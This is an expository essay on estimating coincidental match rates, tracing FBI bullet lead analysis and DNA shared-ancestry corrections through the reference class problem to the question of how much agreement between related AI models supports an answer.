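The rates in the formula must be rates of matching the particular item in evidence. They are easily confused with the chance that at least two items in a collection match each other, which can be very different. In the birthday problem, the standard illustration, the probability that at least two of 23 people share a birthday is 0.51. The probability that one particular person shares a birthday with any of the other 22 is about 0.06, because only 22 of the 253 possible pairs include that person.

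An appendix to the National Research Council's bullet report concludes that the birthday problem doesn't apply to bullet lead. One reason is that an examiner compares a specific crime bullet with the suspect's bullets, so a match between two of the suspect's own bullets is irrelevant. Another is that there are thousands of distinguishable compositions, compared with 365 birthdays. The committee recalculated the chance that at least two bullets match, assuming 5,000 equally common compositions. The table adds the chance that one particular bullet matches at least one of the others.

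| Bullets in the collection | Any two match | One particular bullet matches another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 23 | 0.049 | 0.004 |
| 55 | 0.258 | 0.011 |

The committee's suggested information sheet for lawyers draws the same distinction in words. According to the sheet, some compositions will probably repeat among thousands of batches of lead, but any given composition is unlikely to repeat within the next several years. Finkelstein and Levin thought this sounded reasonable, but objected that the report gives no support for either statement and doesn't define "quite low", its phrase for the probability that a given composition repeats.

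The distinction matters more because real compositions are not equally common. If half of a brand's bullets had one composition and the other half were divided equally among 100 rare ones, two random bullets would match about 25 percent of the time, almost always because both had the common composition. But the coincidence probability would be 50 percent for a crime bullet with the common composition and 0.5 percent for one with a rare composition, so the 25 percent figure would be wrong for every bullet in the brand.

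The same thing happens in the box from lot 6000, where six of the ten bullets had around 50 ppm of antimony. Each of those six matches five of the nine other bullets, or 56 percent. If the remaining four match nothing, their rate is zero. The 33 percent match rate for pairs is the average across all ten bullets (0.6 × 0.56), and no single bullet in the box has that rate. It is still a sensible estimate when all one knows about a bullet is that it came from such a box, because the bullet might or might not belong to the cluster. Rahn points out that the clusters in the three boxes lie far from the Kennedy specimens, which is an objection to using the pair rate once the composition is known. One would then want the match rate in boxes that contain a bullet with about 800 ppm, but nobody has measured enough boxes to estimate it.

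The National Research Council gives a third reason why the analogy fails. Bullets made at the same time tend to end up in the same box, and such boxes may go to the same area, so a suspect's bullets, unlike the birthdays, are not independent. This dependence can help or hurt an innocent suspect.

Suppose a suspect owns 50 cartridges, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching the crime bullet. If their compositions are independent, the chance of at least one match is about 1 percent. If all 50 have the same composition, the chance is 1 in 5,000, because either all of them match or none do. Finkelstein and Levin mention that the usual practice is to multiply the single-comparison probability by the number of comparisons. This gives an upper limit, which is much too high when the cartridges are all the same. But if the culprit bought his ammunition in the same shop, the chance that each cartridge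 matches could be close to 1 instead of 1 in 5,000, and an examiner who found 50 matches would be counting one coincidence 50 times.

### Shared ancestry in DNA evidence

DNA experts faced the same difficulty in the early 1990s. A DNA profile records which variants, or alleles, a person has at several places on the genome, called loci. People inherit one allele per locus from each parent. Laboratories used the product rule to estimate how common a profile was. The rule multiplies the population frequencies of all the profile's alleles and doubles the result for each locus where the two alleles differ. But an innocent suspect and the true culprit may come from the same community, and an allele that is rare in the country may be common in that community because many members inherited it from the same ancestors.

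*A method for quantifying differentiation between populations at multi-allelic loci* (Balding and Nichols, 1995) describes a dispute over differences between subpopulations. Lewontin and Hartl, among others, argued that uncertainty about these differences might invalidate the usual calculation. Others, including Chakraborty and Kidd, thought the differences were typically small enough to ignore. A 1992 American report proposed a compromise, the ceiling principle, which used deliberately high estimates of allele frequencies. Balding and Nichols objected that nobody could tell how much caution was enough without working out how strongly the profiles of culprit and suspect were correlated.

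They instead defined the relevant quantity as the probability that another possible culprit has the profile, given that the defendant has it, because a match involves two people and a profile's frequency concerns only one. If the two might share ancestors, this probability is higher than the profile's frequency, because the defendant's profile gives information about which profiles are common among people like him.

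The simplest version considers one copy of a locus from each of two people in the same subpopulation. Let p be the frequency of allele A in the wider population. Let θ be the probability that both copies descend from a single copy in a common ancestor within the subpopulation. (Balding and Nichols write F for θ.)

- With probability θ, the two copies have the same origin. They are then both A whenever the ancestral copy was A, which has probability p.
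- With probability 1 − θ, they have separate origins. They are then both A with probability p × p.

Adding the two cases gives

P(both have A) = θp + (1 − θ)p²

The probability that the first copy is A is simply p. Dividing by it gives the probability that the second has A, given that the first does:

P(second has type A given that the first has it) = θ + (1 − θ)p

This is the mixture formula again, with w = θ, a match rate of 1 for copies with a shared origin, and a rate of p for all others.

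When p is small, θ accounts for nearly all of the match probability. With θ = 0.03, an allele that 20 percent of copies carry has a match probability of 22.4 percent, so the correction hardly matters. At a frequency of 1 percent, the match probability is 4 percent, four times the frequency. At 0.1 percent, it is 3.1 percent, 31 times the frequency. However rare the allele is, the probability never falls below 3 percent. A match on a rare allele is good evidence that the source was not an unrelated stranger, but the allele's rarity in the country is little help in estimating how many of the defendant's distant relatives also inherited it.

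Small errors at each locus multiply across a profile. For a locus where a person has two different alleles, A and B, the match probability of Balding and Nichols is

2[θ + (1 − θ)p_A][θ + (1 − θ)p_B] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)]

Suppose a profile has four such loci, and every allele has a frequency of 5 percent. The product rule gives a match probability of 1 in 1.6 billion. With θ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1 in 14 million, more than 100 times as high. The second figure is still strong evidence, but Balding and Nichols point out that a factor of this size could be crucial in a case with little evidence besides the DNA.

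The value of θ was uncertain. Balding and Nichols cite a survey of older genetic markers in which the median θ was 0.8 percent among Europeans, 2.7 percent among Africans and 4.3 percent among Asians, but warn that such surveys may not apply directly to forensic work. They also warn against relying on a statistical test for differences between groups, since a test may miss a difference simply because the sample is too small. They recommend instead estimating the size of the effect, with a margin of uncertainty. Their criticism of such tests also applies to Sturdivan's test on the four lots of Kennedy ammunition.

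Using an average value of θ can also cause errors. Each matching locus makes it more plausible that the defendant and the other possible culprit share ancestors, so a match at the next locus is less surprising. Balding and Nichols give an example in which θ averages 1 percent but is occasionally much higher. Treating it as exactly 1 percent produces a threefold error for a four-locus profile whose alleles each have a frequency of 5 percent, and a 34-fold error if each has a frequency of 1 percent.

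The same is true of bullets. Take w = 0.1 and the earlier rates of 0.40 and 0.03, and consider the probability that two items from the rival source both match. Either both items come from the shared batch or neither does, so if matches are otherwise independent, the probability is 0.1 × 0.40² + 0.9 × 0.03² = 0.0168. This is nearly four times the 0.0045 obtained by squaring the single-match probability of 0.067, because the first match raises the probability of a shared batch from 10 to about 60 percent.

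The National Academies' *Statistical Issues* gives some support to the view that the choice of population matters little for DNA. Most of the markers that laboratories used have no known function, so there was no reason to expect blood donors or men in paternity suits to differ from anyone else at those markers. Estimates from databases assembled in different ways were quite similar. This reassurance does not extend to bullets, because the bullets in a box share a production history and stay together through distribution.

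In *DNA profile match probability calculation* (1994), Balding and Nichols argued that ignoring shared ancestry is consistently unfair to innocent suspects, though the effect is usually small. In 1995 they reported that some British courts were already using their method.

### The philosophical problem and the proposed answers

Estimating θ or w requires deciding which group a case belongs to. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1866. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide inference, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He proposes to treat all probability as conditional. A bullet then has one probability of matching given that it came from a certain box and another given only that it came from a certain brand, but no unconditional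 probability of matching. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, though one still has to decide which to use, as Hájek accepts.

The best-known legal example is that of Charles Shonubi, who was caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. He had made seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes how an expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the airport to calculate a 99 percent chance that he had brought in at least 2,090.2 grams on the earlier trips. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and Colyvan, Regan and Ferson asked in 2001 why the court should compare him with other smugglers rather than other toll collectors.

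Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, turned this into a general objection to measuring evidence with likelihood ratios. They argued that nothing in nature marks one class as correct, so the ratio for a match is arbitrary. Dale Nance replied in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) that such problems are everywhere, but that choosing a class by judgement doesn't rule out formal analysis afterwards. Nance is right about that, but the reply doesn't explain how to choose the class well.

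The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. In the Kennedy dispute, this rule favours bullets from the same box over bullets of the same brand, if ten bullets from a box count as reliable statistics. But it would favour the box even if the question were about a second gunman who had never been near Oswald's box. There is also no obvious place to stop narrowing the class. A class defined by every known fact about a case has one member, and Kotsoglou argues in *The specific evidence rule* that such a class is no longer a reference class because it has lost its generality.

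Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposes to borrow a method from statistics. A statistician fitting a curve to data can choose one that is too simple and misses the pattern, or one that is so complicated that it follows random noise. Cheng argues that a class that is too broad resembles the simple curve, and one that is too narrow resembles the complicated curve. Formulas called model selection criteria balance the two risks. The best known is Akaike's Information Criterion:

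AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of estimated quantities in the model, and L is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the model when those quantities are set to their best-fitting values. The model with the lower value is better. Cheng concedes that no one knows how to find the best possible model, but a court only has to decide which side has proposed the better class.

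For Guinn's 14 bullets, this method would probably favour treating the four lots as one population. Giving each lot its own average requires three more estimates, which adds 6 to the AIC. If Sturdivan's test was an ordinary analysis of variance, its p-value of 0.669 implies that the improved fit would subtract only about 2. For the 30 bullets from three boxes, the AIC would very likely favour treating the boxes separately, because their typical antimony levels differ so much. The preferred class would therefore depend on which data someone had collected, even though the facts of the shooting were the same.

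Cheng's method can show whether knowing a bullet's box helps to predict its composition, and therefore whether the within-batch rate differs enough from the population rate to need separate treatment. It can't show whether the rival bullet came from Oswald's box, because the measurements contain no information about who bought which bullets.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, suggests a simpler approach. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome, and the right class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. Being a Nigerian drug courier at that airport was relevant to how much heroin Shonubi carried, while collecting tolls, as far as anyone knew, was not. This approach answers the toll-collector question well but works less well when the ideal class has too few members. Franklin gives the example of judging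 whether a Texan philosopher is a millionaire when 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are, and no one has data on Texan philosophers. He calls the problem of combining such conflicting figures unsolved.

For the Kennedy bullets, the relevant features presumably include brand, lot and box. But Franklin's rule applies only to a case whose features are known, and nobody knows the lot or box of a hypothetical bullet. Those features depend on the rival explanation, so the rule becomes useful once someone has specified that explanation. If the explanation is that a second gunman bought the same brand independently, the reference class should be defined only by features of his purchase that are correlated with antimony content, such as the year or region of sale.

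This is the main reason to choose the class by the contested hypothesis. The denominator of a likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the rival explanation is true, so the rival explanation supplies the condition that Hájek calls for. If the rival explanation is a third bullet from Oswald's own supply, w is close to 1 and the box is the right class. If it is an unconnected gunman using the same brand, w is close to 0 and the brand is the right class. If the two men might have bought from the same shipment, w is somewhere between.

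Courts have struggled to choose the right population. In one California murder case, People v. Pizarro, an FBI analyst gave the frequency of a DNA profile among Hispanics, the defendant's ethnic group. The appeal court objected that this figure was irrelevant if the culprit was Asian. The court was right that the defendant's ethnicity doesn't determine who else might have committed the crime, though it can still matter if the other possible culprits share his ancestry. In the Florida case of Darling v. State, the expert instead gave separate figures for several groups the culprit could have belonged to.

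Separate figures for each group still need to be combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a hypothetical profile shared by 1 in 10 people in group A and 1 in 100 million in group B. Always using the figure most favourable to the defendant would make a match almost useless as evidence, even if the culprit almost certainly belonged to group B. If 1 percent of the possible culprits belong to group A, the mixture formula gives about 1 in 1,000, which is far from both figures and comes almost entirely from group A.

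An advocate could invent a rival explanation that produces a convenient rate, but the gain is limited by how unlikely that explanation was before anyone tested the lead. For example, a defence lawyer might suppose that the real culprit drew his cartridges from the defendant's own box, which would raise the coincidence probability in the earlier example from 0.03 to 0.40. If only 1 percent of the plausible alternatives involve a shared box, then w = 0.01 and the overall coincidence probability rises only to 0.034.

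Allen and Pardo's objection still partly holds, because someone has to judge w. This is easier than choosing among unlimited classes, since the judgement concerns an event in the world (whether two people's ammunition came from the same batch) and evidence can bear on it. The National Academies recommend giving results for a range of prior odds when the odds are uncertain, and one can do the same for w. With rates of 0.40 and 0.03, the likelihood ratio stays above 10 as long as w is below about 0.19. People who disagree about the exact value of w may still agree that it is below 0.19.

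## Estimating the coincidence rate from clustered records

After choosing a comparison group, an analyst has to estimate its match rate from records, which usually come in clusters. If police seize a box of cartridges and the laboratory measures ten of them, the file gains ten similar entries. Most of these match because the bullets came from the same pot of lead, so they don't show how often unrelated bullets match. The obvious remedy is to keep one entry from each source and discard the rest.

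For years, FBI examiners assumed that each batch of bullet lead was unique, as the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported, and Finkelstein and Levin cite testimony that put the rate of false matches at zero. When critics challenged this in court, the FBI counted the coincidental matches in its archive of bullet measurements.

### One bullet per source

The study drew on about 23,000 bullets and shot pellets from about 1,000 cases between 1989 and 2002. (The National Research Council reports more than 71,000 bullets in the file, but the larger number hardly changes the calculations below.) For each case, the FBI kept one specimen from each combination of calibre, style and alloy class, which is graded by antimony content. If several specimens qualified, it chose at random among those with the most elements measured. *Statistical Analysis of Bullet Lead Data* (Kafadar and Spiegelman, 2004) reprints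 the FBI's notes on this procedure, which left 1,837 specimens. More than half of the cases supplied only one specimen, and one supplied 21.

Comparing every specimen with every other makes 1,837 × 1,836 / 2 = 1,686,366 pairs. Two specimens matched if, for every element measured, their averages differed by less than twice the sum of their standard deviations. The National Research Council's committee repeated the FBI's count and found 693 matching pairs, or 1 in 2,433. Only 854 specimens had measurements of all seven elements. These formed 364,231 pairs, of which 47 matched, or 1 in 7,750. The FBI's published figures differ slightly. *Forensic Significance of Bullet Lead Compositions* (Koons and Buscaglia, 2005) reports 674 matching pairs, or 1 in 2,502, and a rate of 1 in 7,284 for specimens with all seven elements measured.

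These rates are averages over bullets that differ widely in how often they match others. By the committee's count, 1,393 specimens matched nothing, while 55 matched between 5 and 33 others each. Those 55 make up 3 percent of the sample but fill 784 of the 1,386 places in the matching pairs (two per pair). The specimen with 33 matches, which the laboratory had measured for only three elements, matched 1 in 56 of the others. A rate of 1 in 2,433 would greatly understate the chance of a coincidental match for a crime bullet like that one.

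The number of pairs also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If the 1.7 million pairs were independent, the standard error of the match rate would be about 4 percent of its value. But each specimen is in 1,836 pairs, and a few specimens account for most of the matches. If we treat specimens as the sampling units, the committee's counts imply a standard error of roughly 15 to 20 percent. For a study like this, the number of separate sources is a better measure of size than the number of comparisons.

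### How the selection can hide coincidences

Keeping one bullet per source is a sensible way to estimate how often different melts match. The FBI's sample may include some melts more than once, although according to the FBI's notes each known source of lead appears only once. The FBI removed duplicates only within cases, and one melt can fill hundreds of thousands of boxes, so two specimens from different cases may share a melt. Some of the 693 matches may therefore be genuine, so Finkelstein and Levin concluded that the rate of false matches was below 1 in 2,433.

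Other features of the selection push the estimate down. Alloy class depends on antimony, one of the elements being compared, so specimens of the same calibre and style from one case were in the sample only because they differed in antimony. This has little effect on its own, since only about 1,850 of the 1.7 million pairs come from the same case.

The discarded bullets matter more. A box often contains bullets from several melts, all made by the same manufacturer and probably at around the same time. Among pairs of bullets from different melts, those from the same box seem the most likely to match by chance, and the FBI's procedure removed them along with the true duplicates.

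Many of the remaining pairs are bullets that nobody would confuse, such as a .22 bullet from 1990 and a large hunting bullet from 2001. Suppose the sample contained ten equally common types that never match each other. Only a tenth of the pairs would be of the same type, and all the matches would be among them, so the match rate within a type would be 10/2,433, or about 1 in 243. An examiner usually knows the calibre of the crime bullet and often its maker, and so needs the rate within that type. Bullets in the archive may also differ more than bullets made in the same year. Finkelstein and Levin point out that the composition of bullet lead may have changed over the fourteen years, and the FBI had noticed a decline in silver.

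It would have been worse to identify duplicates by their composition. In the FBI's grouping method, called chaining, a bullet joins a group if it matches any member. The committee tried this on a randomly chosen specimen, number 1,044. It matched 12 others, and the matches of those 12 brought the total to 42, many of them quite unlike each other. By construction, no two bullets from different chained groups match, so if the FBI had kept one bullet from each group, it would have found a coincidence rate of exactly zero, whatever the lead was like. A study has to identify duplicates by where the items came from, without using the agreement it is meant to measure.

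### A sample of which population?

The committee did not accept 1 in 2,433 as the false match rate. It objected that the 1,837 bullets were not a random sample, even of the bullets the FBI had analysed. The selection had probably made them more varied than ordinary bullets, so they would match by coincidence less often, and the committee could not tell how much less.

Finkelstein, who had served on the committee, and Levin complained that the committee had never defined the population against which to judge this bias. Its report refers in one place to all bullets the FBI collected in criminal investigations, and in another to a full set of bullets from different melts. Finkelstein and Levin suggested using all bullets from different melts that police had sent to the FBI.

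The complaint is fair, because an estimate can be biased only relative to a true value, and the true value is undefined until someone names the population. But the population the critics suggest still pools every type of bullet and fourteen years of production, so its match rate would be too low for most actual cases. The committee came closer to a usable answer when it noted that the rate can depend on the bullet's manufacturer and type, and that an analyst may want to restrict the comparison accordingly.

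The committee also ran simulations, which gave much higher rates. Two bullets that differed by 3 percent in every element matched under the FBI's rule about 40 percent of the time, and two that differed by 10 percent matched about 13 percent of the time. Finkelstein and Levin correctly objected that these are not coincidence probabilities, because few bullets from different melts are that similar. In the FBI's sample, the differences for five of the elements ranged from 20 to 52 percent. Getting a coincidence probability from the simulations would mean weighting each rate by how often differences of that size occur, which again requires a sample from a defined population.

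Because the committee had no rate it trusted, it recommended that experts give no number and say only that bullets from the same melt are more likely to match than bullets from different melts. Finkelstein and Levin pointed out that this would be literally true of any test with a false match rate below 100 percent.

A federal court in Illinois had already considered the archive study in United States v. Mikos (2003). The prosecution wanted an FBI expert to testify that bullets probably came from the same melt. According to Finkelstein and Levin, Judge Guzman excluded the opinion because the FBI had used no scientifically accepted sampling procedure. He added that 1,837 bullets were too few to represent the 150 billion made in the United States over thirty years.

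The point about size is mistaken, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. Finkelstein and Levin thought the judge may have been too quick to fault the sampling procedure. The FBI had used most of its cases and then sampled from clusters of bullets within them, and cluster sampling is a standard technique. But their defence is incomplete, because the FBI counted every specimen equally, and a proper cluster sample weights each selected item by the number of items it stands for. The cases that police chose to send to the FBI also may not represent the ammunition that people own.

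The ruling was probably right for a different reason, which Finkelstein and Levin give elsewhere in their article. "Probably from the same melt" is a claim about posterior odds, which depend on prior odds, and a chemist is no better able than a juror to judge the prior odds.

The FBI also argued that its long experience could take the place of a formal study. This argument was weak because examiners never learned whether the bullets they matched came from the same melt, so they could have made false matches for decades without noticing.

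### Putting the clusters back

To avoid the dispute over selection, Finkelstein and Levin proposed that the FBI draw a random sample from the whole archive, remove nothing, and count every match, true or false. The resulting rate would be an upper limit on the rate of false matches.

They also estimated what the coincidence rate would be. Suppose there are n cases, each with two clusters of c bullets, and m pairs of clusters match when one bullet represents each cluster. As a worst case, suppose all the bullets within a cluster match each other.

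- With one bullet per cluster, there are 2n bullets and about 2n² pairs. The match rate is R = m/2n².
- With all the bullets restored, there are 2nc bullets and about 2n²c² pairs.
- Each matching pair of clusters now produces c² matching pairs of bullets, or mc² in total.
- Each of the 2n clusters also contains c(c − 1)/2 pairs of its own, which adds nc(c − 1) matches.

Dividing the matches by the pairs gives

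R′ ≈ [mc² + nc(c − 1)] / 2n²c² = R + (c − 1)/2nc

Finkelstein and Levin used R = 1/2,400, n = 1,000 and c = 10, where n and c roughly match the FBI's archive. Then R′ = 1/2,400 + 9/20,000, or about 1 in 1,154. If the file held 71,000 bullets, the clusters would average about 35 bullets each, and R′ would be about 1 in 1,100.

So even if the FBI had discarded no duplicates, the rate would only have about doubled, which is reassuring about one part of the committee's objection. But the bound depends on the clusters being similar in size, because the number of pairs within a cluster grows with the square of its size. If the sizes varied enough for their standard deviation to equal their mean of 10, R′ would be about 1 in 730. Restoring the clusters also doesn't separate the mixed types and years, so most of the pairs behind the 1 in 1,154 are still pairs that an examiner would never need to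 compare.

Anyone estimating a coincidence rate from clustered records can calculate it twice, once with one item per source and once with every item. If the two rates are close, the treatment of duplicates has little effect on the estimate.

### From the same melt to the same person

Even a very low rate of false matches supports only the inference that two bullets came from the same melt. Linking the bullets to the defendant is a further step, which Finkelstein and Levin treat separately. It depends on the size of the melt and on where shops sold its bullets.

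Let f be the false match rate. Let s be the probability that the defendant would own a bullet from the same melt as the crime bullet even though someone else fired it. Suppose also that the defendant's cartridges would be almost certain to include a match if he were the source. This is reasonable if the laboratory tests all of them and he has not used up those from the relevant melt. Then

likelihood ratio ≈ 1 / [s + (1 − s)f]

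This is the mixture formula with the melt as the batch, and it is roughly 1/s when f is much smaller than s. The table shows how much the result depends on s, using the lowest and highest archive rates above.

| s | Likelihood ratio if f = 1/7,750 | Likelihood ratio if f = 1/1,154 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7,750 | 1,154 |
| 0.001 | 886 | 536 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

If one innocent person in a hundred would have a bullet from the melt, a nearly sevenfold disagreement about the false match rate changes the ratio by only about 7 percent. If one in ten would, the disagreement makes no practical difference. For connecting a bullet to a person, s usually matters more than f, although most of the argument in court and on the committee was about f.

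Jurors can't easily estimate s themselves. Finkelstein and Levin mention a comparison with a case in which a witness saw the culprit in a red ski parka and an investigator found one in the suspect's closet. Jurors have some idea how common red parkas are, but no idea how many of their neighbours own bullets from a particular pot of lead.

The archive sample can't be used to estimate s either, because it gives a composition the same weight whether 12,000 or 35 million bullets share it. Suppose that 100 melts went into the ammunition sold in a region, and that one of them accounts for half of all the bullets. That melt would make up only 1 percent of a sample with one bullet per melt. Such a sample is right for estimating how often different sources coincide, but estimating how often two strangers' items will match requires a sample that reflects what people own, including duplicates. An analyst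 of AI models faces the same choice between sampling one model per lineage and sampling models in proportion to their use.

### Local concentration

A national survey of ownership would still not be enough, because s depends on what people near the crime could buy. The National Research Council noted that residents of a large city may have access to ammunition from more melts than residents of a small town. Spiegelman and colleagues wrote in 2007 that nobody had comprehensively sampled bullet composition by manufacturer, location or period.

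Cole, Tobin and colleagues used retail sampling to study the problem in *A retail sampling approach to assess impact of geographic concentrations*. Spiegelman and Tobin (2015), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, write that a study of retail distribution found "shocking" local and regional concentrations of bullets with the same composition. They don't give figures, and Tobin, a former FBI metallurgist, was a leading critic of bullet lead analysis. Halkides (2020), in *Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis, Minute Numbers with Infinitesimal Meaning*, gives a second-hand figure, citing the forensic scientist Max Houck for a calculation that 87 to 100 percent of the bullets at one Alaskan outlet had the same packing code.

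A single shop in Alaska may be an extreme case. Bullets with the same packing code can also differ in composition, since one lot can contain bullets from many melts. This mixing can increase an innocent customer's risk of a false match.

Suppose a shop sells ammunition from one lot, in which 14 compositions, the most that chemists have found in one box, are equally common and thoroughly mixed. Two bullets picked at random from the shop have a 1 in 14 chance of matching. But an innocent customer with a box of 50 has a 97.5 percent chance (1 − (13/14)⁵⁰) of having at least one bullet that matches the crime bullet. The culprit's box would contain a match about as often, so finding a match would barely help identify which of the shop's customers fired the shot.

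The FBI might have been able to check its own archive for local concentration, since it presumably knew which police force had sent in each bullet. Two unconnected shootings in the same area and year are a reasonable stand-in for a defendant and a stranger. If the 1,005 cases were spread evenly over fifty states and fourteen years, about 720 pairs of cases would share both a state and a year. If none of those pairs matched, the statewide rate would probably be below about 0.4 percent. Several matches would suggest that the national rate was misleading. A state is much larger than a town, so even finding no matches would not rule out the most worrying possibility, a high rate within one town.

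### The end of the FBI's programme

The FBI had used the method in about 2,500 cases by the time it stopped in 2005, and about a fifth of those cases went to trial, according to Halkides. Giannelli (2010) notes in *Comparative Bullet Lead Analysis* that the FBI at first defended the technique against its critics. FBI laboratories have since concluded that bullets from one batch don't always match, because the composition changes slightly during manufacture, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Criminal Convictions in Question After FBI Bullet Evidence Discredited*.

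That is true, but the larger problem was that nobody knew how many other people near a shooting owned bullets that would also have matched. An uneven melt mostly helps defendants, because a guilty defendant's bullets may fail to match. When a match does occur, it points to a smaller volume of lead, with fewer other owners. The committee observed that such unevenness would make a match stronger evidence.

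After the committee's report and later press investigations, the FBI sent form letters to organisations of prosecutors and defence lawyers. Halkides quotes Giannelli, who called the letters "grossly inadequate" because they highlighted neither the problem nor its significance. An FBI examiner had given the figure of 1 in 4 million at the trial of James Earhart, whom Texas executed before several state courts stopped accepting the evidence.

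## Carrying the argument over to AI models: three questions and their comparison groups

This reasoning extends to AI models by analogy. Likelihood ratios apply to any two things that might agree, but bullets fall into boxes, lots and melts because of how they are made and sold, and models may not fall into comparable groups. The table gives the nearest equivalents. A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, and a family is a group of models that share a base model or developer.

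| Bullets | AI models | What the members share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | Checkpoint | The same weights |
| Lot | Family | A base model or a developer |
| Melt | Training data | Raw material that also went into other families |
| Brand | All models | Broadly similar methods of production |

Training data is a good match for the melt, since one melt goes into many lots and the same web pages go into many model families. The checkpoint is a poor match for the box, which can contain bullets of 14 different compositions. Two copies of a checkpoint are identical, and their answers differ only because models generate words partly at random, so two answers from one checkpoint are more like two fragments of one bullet.

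Asking a model again is therefore a weak check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed repeated answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 attempts at a question, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

When two different models give the same answer, a user may want to know whether it is right. A developer may ask whether someone copied one model from the other, and a regulator may ask how often both will fail at once. Each question needs its own comparison group.

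### Does agreement support the answer?

For the user, the rival explanation is that both models made the same mistake, so the relevant rate is how often models as closely related as these two do so.

Take a question with ten possible answers and a model, A, that is right 80 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong answers. The probability that A gives a particular answer is 0.80 if that answer is right and 0.20/9, or about 0.022, if a different answer is right, so the likelihood ratio is 36. If all ten answers were equally plausible beforehand, the odds that A's answer is right rise from 1:9 to 4:1.

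Model B then gives the same answer. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of

P(B gives A's answer | A is right) / P(B gives A's answer | A is wrong)

If B is equally accurate and its errors are independent of A's, the ratio is again 36, and the odds rise to 144 to 1. If B is instead a sibling that repeats 97 percent of A's correct answers and 90 percent of its errors, the ratio is 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, and the probability that the answer is right rises only from 80 to 81 percent. The sibling's accuracy is between 78 and 80 percent, so its benchmark score would not reveal that it shares most of A's errors.

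Often the user doesn't know whether B is a sibling. The user can then apply the mixture formula from the bullet case, averaging the top and bottom of the ratio separately. With a 10 percent chance that B is a sibling, the top is 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.817 and the bottom is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.022 = 0.11. The ratio drops from 36 to 7.4, so even a 10 percent chance of shared ancestry removes most of the value of the agreement.

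A sibling's disagreement, unlike its agreement, is almost as informative as an independent model's. If the sibling gives a different answer, the ratio is 0.03/0.10, or 0.3, and the odds on A's answer fall from 4:1 to 1.2:1. An independent model's disagreement would lower them to about 0.8:1. But the sibling rarely disagrees, and it exposes only 10 percent of A's errors, compared with 98 percent for the independent model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on practical tasks, describes the same asymmetry. Its testers discovered the first wrong translation they had missed when a second model, which they had tried for cost reasons, produced a different one.

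Models from different developers fall between the independent model and the sibling. On a leaderboard where most questions had ten options, Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time when both were wrong. Using that figure in the example lowers the independent model's ratio from 36 to about 9.5. Models also tend to err on the same questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.47 between models of different families. If the example also includes that correlation, B is wrong 58 percent of the time when A is wrong, and the ratio drops to about 3.7. The two figures come from different sets of models, so 3.7 is only an illustration, but it is probably more realistic than 36.

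Liu is nevertheless the main defender of agreement as evidence. He argues that separately trained models give the same answer when they are right but different answers when they are wrong. In one test, a model produced 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Choosing the model's most frequent answer gave 11 correct results. Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of models from different developers gave 17, the most possible from those candidates.

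Liu also recorded how often the panel was right when all four members agreed. The 99.5 percent he found on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, sounds conclusive, but the panel's most common answer was usually right on those problems anyway. Dividing the odds after unanimity by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio of unanimity itself:

| Test | Most common answer right | Right when unanimous | Likelihood ratio |
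| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | about 9 |
| GPQA (science) | 36.9% | 76.9% | about 6 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 45.8% | 70.2% | about 3 |

The first ratio is rough, because the panel was unanimously wrong on only two of the 500 problems. Liu is right that agreement between models from different developers is evidence, and on these tests it was much stronger evidence than agreement from a sibling model, which had a ratio of 1.08. It was still much weaker than agreement between independent models would be, since each of three further independent models would multiply the odds. Liu traced the shared errors in science to conventions that all the models applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question specified a different one.

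A second defence uses disagreement between models. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one model rated the words of another model's answer. On a broad multiple-choice test, a randomly chosen wrong answer was rated more improbable than a randomly chosen right one 73 percent of the time. Using the answering model's own uncertainty instead gave 59 percent, and guessing would give 50. The model doing the rating didn't have to be the stronger of the two. The method is useful for deciding which answers to check, but too weak to certify any of them.

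Ding is more sceptical. He compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions, using a chance level that allowed for each model's preference for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and the mid-sized Claude model were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The samples are small, and for the largest Claude model the excess was not statistically significant. Ding concludes that agreement across families doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, and this is compatible with Liu's results.

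Subject matter can also lead models to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Part of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones, and Liu concedes that voting doesn't beat the best member of a very unequal panel.

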